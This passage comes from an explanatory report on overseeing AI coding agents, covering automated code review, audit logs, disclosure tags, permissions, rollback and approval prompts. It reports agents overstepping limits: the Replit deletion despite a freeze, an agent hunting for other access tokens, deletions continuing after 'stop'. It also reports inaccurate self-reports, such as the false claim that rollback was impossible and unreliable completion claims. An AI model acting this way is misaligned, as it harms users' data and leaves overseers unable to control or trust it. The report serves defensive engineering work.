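| Agent that follows a saved prompt for one kind of task | 60 days with no incidents, few reverts and few human rejections | Risk score and AI review, with a daily limit |
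| Person | A suitable job and a place on a rota for handling failures | Risk score and AI review, with a stricter risk limit |

Meta calls the saved prompts runbooks. Each has its own track record, so RADAR can block a runbook whose changes people often revert while still approving changes from another that does similar work. Meta also permanently bans some runbooks that have caused incidents or that edit sensitive code.

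Static rules then prevent RADAR from approving changes to open-source code, to code covered by US financial-reporting law, or to anything that requires extra reviewers. For changes written by people, RADAR also checks lists of forbidden files and phrases.

The next step is the Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Meta (2025) built it by fine-tuning its Llama language model. Meta first used the score to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when the company restricts changes to avoid outages (*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, 2024). In RADAR, a change from a well-established runbook can merge if its score is in the safest 50%. The usual limit is the safest 20% for other automated sources and the safest 5% for people. Parts of the company can set their own limits, and one has made its limit for automated changes so loose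 that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer.

The AI reviewer sorts each edit into categories. Safe categories include removing unused code, adding tests and correcting comments. Warning signs include a possible bug, a security flaw or a large structural change. The reviewer can approve a change only if every edit is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Models' confidence scores are often too high, so the list of safe categories is probably a more useful limit than the score.

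Finally, the change must pass deterministic checks, which don't depend on a language model's judgement. An approved change from an automated source then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. If a change fails at any stage, RADAR sends it to a human reviewer.

### Whether RADAR reviews better than people

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged were reverted at one-third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

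These comparisons don't show that RADAR is a better reviewer. Suppose that 100,000 simple changes would cause 2 incidents no matter who reviewed them, and 100,000 other changes would cause 100 incidents. A system that handled only the simple changes would have one-fiftieth the incident rate of reviewers who handled the others, even if it approved every change without reading it.

The risk score alone could account for much of the difference. Adams and colleagues give an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then have 6 times the average incident rate (60% ÷ 10%), and the rest would have 0.44 times the average (40% ÷ 90%). That would be a difference of about 13.5 times before anyone reviewed the code. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and requires runbooks to have had no recent incidents, which should widen the gap.

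Another problem is that the paper calculates both rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't merge. If every revert and incident came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high, so one-third would become about 54% and one-fiftieth about one thirty-first. The paper doesn't report how many of the other changes merged later, so the right correction could be smaller.

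A footnote gives better evidence on whether a person would have caught the problems. Experts at Meta examined all the incidents and concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have detected any of them. But these were the company's own experts judging after the event, and their conclusion doesn't cover reverts.

Meta also relaxed one of its risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The paper says this increased approvals without making the code less safe, and gives the later approval rate as 60.31%. But it doesn't give the earlier rate or compare reverts and incidents before and after Meta relaxed the limit. The figures of one-third and one-fiftieth cover the whole period, so they could hide a recent increase in reverts or incidents.

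The claimed time saving also needs correcting. The abstract says RADAR reduces the median time to close a change "by over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. The paper's results table repeats the figure without giving the two medians. If human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, the reduction is about 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, it is about 70%. Either would be a large saving, though some of it may come from RADAR handling easier changes. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review.

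A fair test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare what happened to the two groups. Incidents are rare, so the test would need very many changes, but RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 in a day.

RADAR can be useful to Meta without being better than human reviewers, if the changes it approves do too little harm to justify the time people would spend reviewing them. Whether that is true depends on the actual number of incidents and how serious they were, and the paper gives neither.

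### Choosing changes that need no human reviewer

Yang and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports fully automated review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. The rule for when to check gives a rough limit on that harm. Suppose a human review costs $150 and finds half of the defects. If 16.7% of patches are wrong, the review is worthwhile when a missed defect would cost more than about $1,800. Among patches approved by Opus at high effort, 8.8% are wrong, which raises the threshold to about $3,400. AI approval can therefore replace human review when a defect would cost between $1,800 and $3,400. Below that range, human review isn't worth its cost even without AI approval.

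The threshold would be higher if people tend to miss the same defects as the AI. If the human reviewer found only 30% of the remaining defects, the threshold would be about $5,700. If the 32 disputed patches in the Django experiment are sound, only 2.8% of approved patches are wrong, and the threshold would be about $10,600 even for a reviewer who finds half of the remaining defects. A team needs its own error rates before it relies on a figure like this.

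A good track record can justify automatic approval only if it is long enough. Showing that fewer than 1 change in 10,000 causes an incident takes about 30,000 changes without an incident, by the rule of three. Meta merges enough code to build such a record, but a team of eight would need years, and a new model could make the old record a poor guide. A small team should start with changes that would do little harm if they failed, such as corrections to comments or edits to an internal script, rather than rely on a short record without incidents.

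The team can also have people review a random sample of the changes the AI approves. This gives a direct estimate of the share that are wrong, but a precise estimate needs a fair number of reviews. If people find 2 wrong changes in a sample of 100, the true share could be from about 0.2% to 7%.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* notes that review trains junior developers and spreads knowledge of the system, in addition to finding bugs. Adams and colleagues say RADAR has had little effect on these other benefits so far because the changes it handles differ from the ones people usually review. They give no figures, however, and warn that this could change as RADAR takes on more work.

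Some of the developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues expected companies to keep human review partly for legal reasons, so that someone remains responsible for the code. An AI reviewer can't take on that responsibility. A team that lets one approve changes should make a named engineer responsible for each automated task. That engineer should know what the task changes and be the person contacted when it fails.

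## Audit logs and records of origin

The engineer responsible for an automated task may never have seen the change that failed. To find out what went wrong, they need to know which agent made the change, what instructions it had and which checks the change passed. Provenance is the record of where code came from, including the model, prompt, person and session that produced it. An audit log is a time-stamped record of actions and approvals that the people and agents it covers can't alter.

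Suppose the change that retries failed payments has charged some customers twice. A good log lets the team find out how the mistake happened and who approved it. They can also search for other changes the same agent made from the same prompt, since those may have the same fault. Over time, the team can measure which models and prompts fail most often, as Meta does for each of its runbooks.

A log can reduce the loss from a defect by helping the team find the cause sooner, though it won't stop the retry from charging customers twice. In the earlier billing example, a serious defect costs $10,000 and has a 5% chance of remaining after review. If half of that loss builds up while the team looks for the cause, and a log halves the search time, the log saves $2,500 each time such a defect gets through. That averages $125 per change, far more than an automatic log entry costs.

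### What a log entry should contain

Here is an invented entry for the payment change:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Pull request 812, to retry failed payments |
| Started by | A. Costa, 3 November, 14:02 |
| Model and version | Exact model version, plus version 37 of the team's instruction file |
| Prompt | "Retry failed calls to the payment provider up to three times" |
| Files read | `retry.py`, `client.py`, `test_retry.py` |
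| Commands run | The test command, five times (two failures), with the full output |
| Tests | 14:40: CI ran 412 tests on commit `9b1d`, and all passed |
| Human edits | 14:52: Costa changed the delay between retries, creating commit `c47e` |
| Approver | 15:06: B. Lind approved commit `c47e` |
| Merge | 15:10 |

The entry shows two problems. CI tested commit `9b1d`, but Lind approved `c47e`, which includes a later, untested edit. The more serious problem is that the agent never opened `request.py`, the file that gives each payment its request number, so it was probably guessing whether a retry would reuse the original number. The team can now look for other changes to payment code made by an agent that hadn't read that file.

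*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends tying each test verdict to the versions of the code and the checking tool, and to the environment in which the tool ran. The log should also store the agent's output, because the same prompt can produce different code the next time, and the model's maker may have withdrawn that version of the model by then.

A team that compares sources in its log can easily read too much into the differences. Suppose people revert 6 of 200 changes by one version of an agent and 14 of 200 by the next. If both versions were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The newer version may also have had harder tasks, so it helps to record the type of task.

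### Why the agent shouldn't write its own record

Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, measured how often an agent's statements about its work were wrong. Claude models had written all the code for the project, a 21,000-line tool that recovers message formats from Apple's compiled programs. The work took 678 user instructions and 210 commits. Leith split the agent's responses into separate statements and had two AI models from different companies check about 3,900 of them against the code, its history and the session transcripts. The two models' results were within two percentage points of each other. These are the figures from one of them:

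| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Simple fact, such as how many tests passed | 94.3% |
| Explanation of how existing code works | 91.1% |
| Diagnosis of what caused a problem | 89.3% |
| Proposed fix | 79.4% |

The last figure is too low because it counts a proposal as inaccurate if the user decided not to adopt it. Without those cases, it rises to 93.4%. Even when all proposals are excluded, between 21.6% and 23.0% of responses contained at least one wrong statement. A person checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with at least 93% in every category.

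In one response, the agent said that four functions ran "millions of times". It had counted the calls 33 seconds earlier, and the highest count was 296,681. A log would contain the correct count only if it kept the command's output and not just the agent's summary.

Leith had full transcripts for 105 occasions on which the agent wrote code. In 15 of them, tests exposed a real mistake that the agent fixed before committing, so the commit history shows none of these mistakes. Eight were in newly written tests, four were in the program itself, and three were failures to update existing tests. With so few cases, the true rate at which tests expose mistakes could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%, and that excludes mistakes the tests missed.

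Tests don't check what an agent tells the user, though. Sometimes the agent's later work exposed a false statement. Once, when the user couldn't find a file, the agent said the file existed only in its own sandbox, then ran the same command there and got the same error. To find such statements systematically, Leith had to compare the transcripts with the code afterwards. The results come from one project and one family of models, so other agents may be more or less accurate.

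An agent's claim to have finished can be much less reliable than its statements of fact. In one example from Jarmak, a model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. In Jarmak's design, work is ready for verification when the agent reports that it has finished, and counts as complete only when independent evidence confirms it.

The systems around the agent should therefore write the log. The software that passes the agent's commands to the computer can record each command and its output, the CI server can record the tests, and the code-hosting service can record edits and approvals. All of them should send their entries to storage where the agent cannot change or delete them. Each entry can also include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the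 next one. Someone could still remove the newest entries without causing a mismatch, so the team should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere else.

The agent's explanations are also worth keeping if the log marks them as claims. In Leith's project, the agent sometimes did mutation testing, deliberately breaking the code to check that the tests caught the error, and then restored the code. The logged commands and results look the same as when an agent makes a real mistake and fixes it, so a reader needs the explanation to distinguish the two.

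### How code loses its provenance

Teams can record where code came from in several ways. A commit trailer is a line at the end of the message that the version-control system Git stores with each commit. A pull-request label is a tag on the website where the team reviews code. Line-level attribution records which lines came from an agent, often through a plug-in for the code editor. A signed build record identifies the commit that the build server used to produce each program file, and the server's digital signature lets anyone check that nobody has changed the record.

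| Format | After someone edits the code | After someone squashes the commits | After someone copies the code elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | Stays on the old commit but doesn't show which lines are still the AI's | May disappear, or cover human work too | Lost, unless Git copies the whole commit |
| Pull-request label | Stays the same even if a person rewrites everything | Survives | Lost |
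| Line-level attribution | Unclear for lines that both a person and an agent changed | Lost, unless the tool updates its records | Usually lost |
| Signed build record | Still describes the old build, and the next build gets its own record | Names only the combined commit | Lost for source code, but still matches an exact copy of the built program |

Squashing combines several commits into one. Suppose an agent writes 200 lines in one commit and a person corrects 12 of them in the next. All 200 lines will appear to be the agent's if the combined commit keeps the agent's trailer, and the person's if it doesn't.

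Moving code within a project can also break the link. Git can follow a renamed file by comparing whole files for similarity, but it loses track when someone moves only part of a large file, which was the most common way of reorganising code in Leith's project. Leith's tracing tool therefore searched older files for the same text and, if the text wasn't unique, for the function that contained it. The function search cut the share of code blocks that the tool couldn't trace from 11.4% to less than 2%.

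For most teams, the best commit trailer is probably only the number of a log entry. The system that merges pull requests can add it after any squashing, and the build record can include the resulting commit's ID. Someone investigating a failure can then trace the running program to the commit, and the commit to the full log entry. This method doesn't help if a developer pastes the code into another project.

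### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

In early 2026, the Linux kernel project began asking contributors to disclose AI help in an `Assisted-by` trailer naming the agent and the model version. That July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that model names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* later adopted the short form. It also allows only a person to sign off on a contribution and makes that person fully responsible for it.

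The short form removed the detail needed to find other code by a faulty model, and it gave reviewers little information. David Hildenbrand (2026), a kernel developer, wrote that he couldn't tell from the tag how a contributor had used a language model, or whether one had been used when the tag was missing. Another participant in the discussion asked how much AI help should require the tag, since it could cover both a patch generated in one go and one that its author had carefully reviewed. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, reported that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

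By October, only about 10% of changes in the Linux kernel's latest development cycle (1,884 of 18,533) carried the tag disclosing AI use, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One senior maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, while others did not disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. On 8 October, the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that several prominent maintainers supported the patch removing the requirement, but it had not been merged by 16 October.

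The maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. They suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Some maintainers had said they used this information to decide how to review and prioritize a patch, and a cover letter is enough for that. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, similarly requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids "assisted-by" trailers, as Laurent Pinchart (2026) pointed out on the kernel mailing list.

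A cover letter is less useful for investigating a fault years later, because it isn't part of the code's history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, complains that once the tag is gone, nobody will be able to easily tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. But the tag was already a poor guide to this. Suppose 60% of changes used AI but only 10% of all changes carried the tag. If 6% of AI-assisted changes and 3% of other changes had serious defects, the defect rate would be 6% for tagged changes and 4.7% for untagged ones. Judging by the tag, AI-assisted changes would seem to have a defect rate less than a third higher than other changes, when it was actually double.

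Even with perfect compliance, a label carried by nine changes in ten would hardly help a reviewer decide which ones to read closely, and it would rule out only a tenth of the code when something fails. One maintainer suggested, half-jokingly, that the kernel should have a `Not-assisted-by` tag instead. Konstantin Ryabitsev made a more practical suggestion in the July discussion. He had set up his agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which shows what the model did. This is useful even when everyone uses AI, because a reviewer could see that the same model had written both the code and the tests.

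A company is better placed than the kernel project to keep these records because it controls the tools its staff use. It can record the model version and prompt automatically, without relying on staff to remember them or be willing to disclose them. An open-source project can't see what happens on a contributor's computer.

### Secrets, storage and surveillance

A detailed log can expose sensitive information. A developer may paste a customer's record into a prompt to explain a bug, or an agent may print a settings file that contains a password. The log then holds a copy, which more people may be able to read than the original, and which is hard to remove if nobody can alter the log. Software can mask passwords and card numbers before they reach the log, but it will miss some personal details in ordinary sentences.

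A team can reduce this problem by keeping prompts and command output in separate encrypted storage and putting only their hashes in the permanent log. If someone later finds personal data in a prompt, the team can delete the text without breaking the chain of entries. If the text contains a password, the team should also replace the password immediately.

Storage is cheap for a small team. If each pull request produces 5 megabytes of records, the team of eight, with 48 pull requests a week, would add about 12.5 gigabytes a year. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a year's records would cost about 25 cents a month.

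Losing records too early is a bigger risk. The transcripts in Leith's project were deleted after 30 days by default, and some were gone before Leith noticed. Many faults take longer than that to appear. Unless the law requires more, a reasonable policy is to keep the short entry for as long as the code is in use and the full transcript for about a year.

The same log shows how many prompts each developer wrote, what they didn't understand and how quickly they approved their colleagues' code. A manager could use this to rank people, and staff who expect that may move their questions to private accounts, where the company records nothing. The kernel's contributors had no employer reading their prompts, yet some still didn't add a one-line tag because they feared a backlash. A company should say in writing what the log is for, let people open full transcripts only to investigate a particular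 failure, and compare models and prompts instead of individual developers.

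## Human override, limited permissions and rollback

Once a team has found the change that charged customers twice, it still has to stop further charges and return the money. For that, it needs human override, which is a person's working ability to refuse, halt or reverse what an AI system does. This involves four separate powers, and a team can have some of them without the others:

| Power | What must exist beforehand | How to rehearse it |
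|---|---|---|
| Refuse a change | A gate that the agent's account can't pass without a person's approval | Reject a harmless pull request and confirm that the agent's account can't merge it |
| Halt a running agent | A stop control outside the agent, and someone available to use it | Start a long, harmless task, stop it, and time how long its actions continue |
| Reverse a deployed change | The previous version, ready to install, and data it can still read | Return to the previous version at a quiet hour and time it |
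| Restore lost data | Backups that the agent can't change or delete | Restore one to a separate database and compare the records |

A refusal should rule out the outcome as well as the particular command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public website instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that tools let developers reject either one action or a whole approach.

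Typing "stop" may not halt an agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. The stop control should therefore work from outside the agent, by ending its process and revoking its access. A rehearsal of this control should also check that any background jobs the agent started have stopped.

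Even a good stop control can be too slow. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports a deletion that took nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an alleged case in which Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700 files. Requiring approval after the first 20 deletions would help more than a faster stop button.

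### Why reverting code doesn't bring data back

Suppose an agent decides that the shop no longer needs customers' phone numbers, and its change runs this command on the database:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
```

Reverting a pull request doesn't undo a database command that has already run. If the command deleted phone numbers, the restored code will try to read data that no longer exists. It is safer to release code that doesn't use the phone numbers first, then delete them a month later. Until then, the team can still go back to the old version.

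*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for fully undoing an action. Someone must have saved the earlier state, the person or agent undoing the action must have authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleted phone numbers can meet all three if there is a backup. If a shop charges a customer twice, the charge fails the last requirement because money has already left the customer's account. The shop can refund it, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

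Restoring old data can also destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file erased changes someone else had made after the agent's edits. Merging the versions kept both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve any that overlapped.

Restoring a database from a backup loses any changes made since that backup. If the last backup is from 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the orders at 3 p.m., the team loses 13 hours of orders, or about 540 for a shop that takes 1,000 a day. Many databases can also record every change since the last backup, which lets the team return to 2:59 p.m., but someone has to turn this on beforehand.

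*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, warns that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may send a payment again in a slightly different request, which the provider may treat as new. The system should therefore record each completed payment outside the agent and reuse the recorded result. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll an agent back.

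### Least privilege and separate identities

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions needed for its task. Engineers often have broad access because they have to handle emergencies, and an agent that runs under an engineer's account gets all of that access. If the agent has its own account, the team can limit its access, revoke that access without locking out the engineer, and see in the log whether the agent or the engineer took each action.

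The agent that changes the payment retries needs to read the code, edit its own branch and run tests against a simulated payment provider. It doesn't need the production database, the real payment keys or the backups. If it later needs production error messages to investigate a bug, the team can give it read-only access that expires after an hour.

An agent also effectively has the permissions that come with any password it can find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that got a login error and began searching for other access tokens without asking. The company's incident log also includes attempts to change the structure of a production database. Teams should therefore keep production passwords off the machines where agents work.

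*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which only 53% said they restricted what agents could access. Access limits take time to set up, and an agent with too little access will keep stopping to ask for more. But unlike an instruction in a prompt, access limits still work when the agent misunderstands or ignores what the developer wrote.

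### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, developers deploy a change to a small share of users first and expand it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the shop takes 20,000 payments a day and the new retry code double-charges 1 customer in 200. Deploying it to everyone would cause about 100 double charges a day, compared with about one if it went to 1% of customers.

A small first stage also makes the fault harder to notice. By the rule of three, the team needs about 600 payments for a 95% chance that at least one customer pays twice. That takes three days at 1% of customers, or about seven hours at 10%. In an hour at 1%, the team would see only about eight payments and would probably miss the fault. The team also has to count double charges, because monitoring only for crashes would let this fault through every stage.

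Staged rollout doesn't protect a database that all customers share. If the new version deletes customers' phone numbers when it starts, every customer loses theirs, even if only 1% of customers have the new version.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and according to SFist (2025), his instructions also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

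The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts he got the data back. If he had believed the agent, he might not have tried. A team should keep written recovery steps and check the backup system itself rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

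The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. This is a more useful explanation than the agent's own, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it "panicked instead of thinking".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode. Separating the databases does the most to prevent a repeat, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

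Recovery doesn't always work this well. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on its services. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused it. GeekWire summarises that report and Amazon's rebuttal, and Amazon published its own account:

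| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: an engineer's role had the wrong permissions |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Extent | One AWS system | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other incidents | A second outage involving AI tools | No second event in AWS |

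Both sides describe a small interruption in December, and a senior AWS employee quoted by the Financial Times called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". In its published reply, Amazon rejects the claim that AI was to blame but doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. An Amazon spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened outside AWS, in another part of the company. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* says that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours", which goes well beyond either account.

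A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". This is compatible with the claim that engineers let the agent work without intervention, because users can configure which actions Kiro may take.

Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage, but the agent still matters. In the earlier formula, the role's permissions determine how large the loss *L* can be, and who or what uses the role affects the probability *p*. If the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro chose a drastic solution that the role should never have allowed.

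Amazon has since added mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. A second person might have noticed that the role was too broad, but a one-time access review doesn't check what an agent later does with that access.

### Senior sign-off in Amazon's retail business

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, according to the Financial Times. One stopped customers from checking out for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reprints the start of the newspaper's story, which cites a briefing note listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in recent incidents. A longer excerpt in Nexa's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* adds that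 junior and mid-level engineers would need engineers senior to them to sign off on any AI-assisted changes.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone removed the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting. It also cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

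Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements were false, but admitted that its systems had let the engineering team's mistake "have broader impact than it should have".

Both sides accept that the outages happened, that Amazon reviewed them at the meeting, and that an AI tool played some part in one. They disagree about the sign-off rule and how much AI contributed overall.

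Such a rule has drawbacks, whether or not Amazon adopted it. A rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied to the wiki incident, while one covering all AI-assisted work could overload senior staff. In the earlier team of eight, reading everyone's pull requests takes 25 hours a week at 400 lines an hour. If two of the eight are senior and split the other six people's changes, each would spend more than nine hours a week reading. Requiring extra approval only for critical systems would be easier to sustain. Limiting how far one mistake can spread helps whether a person or an AI made it.

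### Why permission prompts become a habit

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic reported in an earlier article on auto mode that users approved 93% of these prompts in Claude Code, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

In an experiment, Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, though they knew they were being evaluated.

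If a developer gets 100 prompts a day and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, they will see one dangerous command every two working weeks, among 999 harmless ones. Each approval lets the work continue, while nearly every refusal is unnecessary, so the developer learns to approve without reading. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful with prompts over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift towards approval among people who review agents' pull requests.

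Approval prompts often don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `setup.py` looks routine, but the developer can't judge it without knowing what the script does.

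Developers who review code carefully aren't much more careful about approving an agent's actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-generated code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, as the figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Without that adjustment, it could have arisen because heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

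### Asking less often

People seem to pay more attention when they approve a whole plan than when they approve individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, although many of the rejected plans probably needed revision rather than being dangerous. In Felder and colleagues' experiment, a tool that lists a plan's assumptions raised the average time spent on review and revision from 8.2 to 18.0 minutes. The agents later followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added with the tool, and 11 of the 18 added with ordinary plan modes, but the commitments differed, so the comparison isn't clean. Approving a plan shouldn't authorise a deletion that the plan doesn't mention.

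Users can also set rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who weren't software professionals. In a simulated day, an agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action individually, some left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and the rest chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

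The people who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than those who approved each action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group. Rules set in advance are therefore more useful when some of them block an action outright, such as deleting production data.

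A team could also require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi applied a rule of this kind to 1,209 recorded harmless runs and found that it would have produced 1,904 prompts. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have produced 1,895, so the more elaborate rule saved no interruptions. The runs included customer-service tasks, in which many actions affect other people. The rule may suit coding better, because version control makes most file edits easy to undo.

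Anthropic's auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project without asking, while a separate model checks riskier commands and blocks those it considers dangerous. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. In an experiment with paid testers, the separate model blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. People caught only 6 that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

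Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and clearly dangerous commands are easier to catch than ambiguous ones. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

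It makes sense for most teams to let an agent edit its own branch freely, deny it access to production data and backups, and require approval only for the few actions in between. Each approval prompt should describe what the action will do and whether the team can undo it. For example, "Deletes 12,400 test orders; no backup exists" gives a developer a reason to stop and think, which the SQL alone may not.

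## Which missing safeguards should stop deployment

A team rarely has every safeguard in place when a change is ready. The security scanner may be broken, the best reviewer may be on holiday, or nobody may have tested the backups. Other checks can make up for some gaps, but a few should stop the release until someone closes them.

### When one check can replace another

When one check for defects is missing, another can often make up for it. Suppose tests, a security scan and a human review each find half of the serious defects, and their misses are independent. Of 100 defects, about 12 get past all three. Without the scan, 25 get through. If the reviewer then takes longer and finds 75%, the number falls back to about 12 (100 × 0.5 × 0.25), and the team loses only the extra review time.

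In the Bun rewrite, tests written for the old version made up for much of the missing human review. A missing transcript of the agent's session matters less if an engineer understands and can explain the code. A team can also do without confidence scores, AI-use labels or a coverage target if its other checks are good.

Other checks can't make up for a missing safeguard if they are all based on the same misreading of the request. They also can't replace a safeguard that isn't meant to find defects, such as the ability to roll back a release. More testing makes a rollback less likely to be needed, but it doesn't help once a fault has reached customers.

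### Four gaps that should block a release

The payment service shows why a team needs a way to halt or reverse a change. If new retry code double-charges 100 customers a day and each case costs the shop $30, restoring the old version within 20 minutes of noticing limits further double charges to one or two customers. If the team can't go back and needs two days to write a fix, another 200 customers are charged twice, costing the shop $6,000, unless it closes the checkout and loses two days of sales.

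Some actions, such as emailing 50,000 customers, can't be undone, but a staged rollout can limit the damage. Teams shouldn't release a change that could do serious harm unless they can stop it, undo it or limit the damage.

A team should stop a release if it has no record of which version is in use, which checks ran on it and who approved it. This is harder to justify than stopping for other missing safeguards, because a record doesn't prevent faults, but other safeguards depend on it. If the team doesn't know which version is running, it can't tell whether the tests and the approval applied to that version, or whether a rollback reached every server. Nobody can reliably reconstruct this record afterwards by asking the agent. The rest of the log is useful, but a release can go ahead without it.

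Someone also has to own the change. Otherwise, there may be no one to press the stop button when the change fails at 3 a.m., and a warning about double charges may sit in a shared inbox for days. The owner needs to understand the change, have the authority to turn it off, and be reachable or have a deputy. Extra approvals, such as the peer review Amazon added for production access, don't replace an owner if every approver assumes someone else will deal with failures.

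Finally, the team needs an independent test of any behaviour that must not go wrong. For the shop, the rules might be to charge each order once, show customers only their own orders, and never delete an unpaid invoice. For each rule that a change could affect, the expected result should not come from the agent that wrote the code. The test needn't be automated. A reviewer can test the first rule by blocking the payment provider's confirmation and checking whether the order is charged twice.

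### What practitioners say they would block

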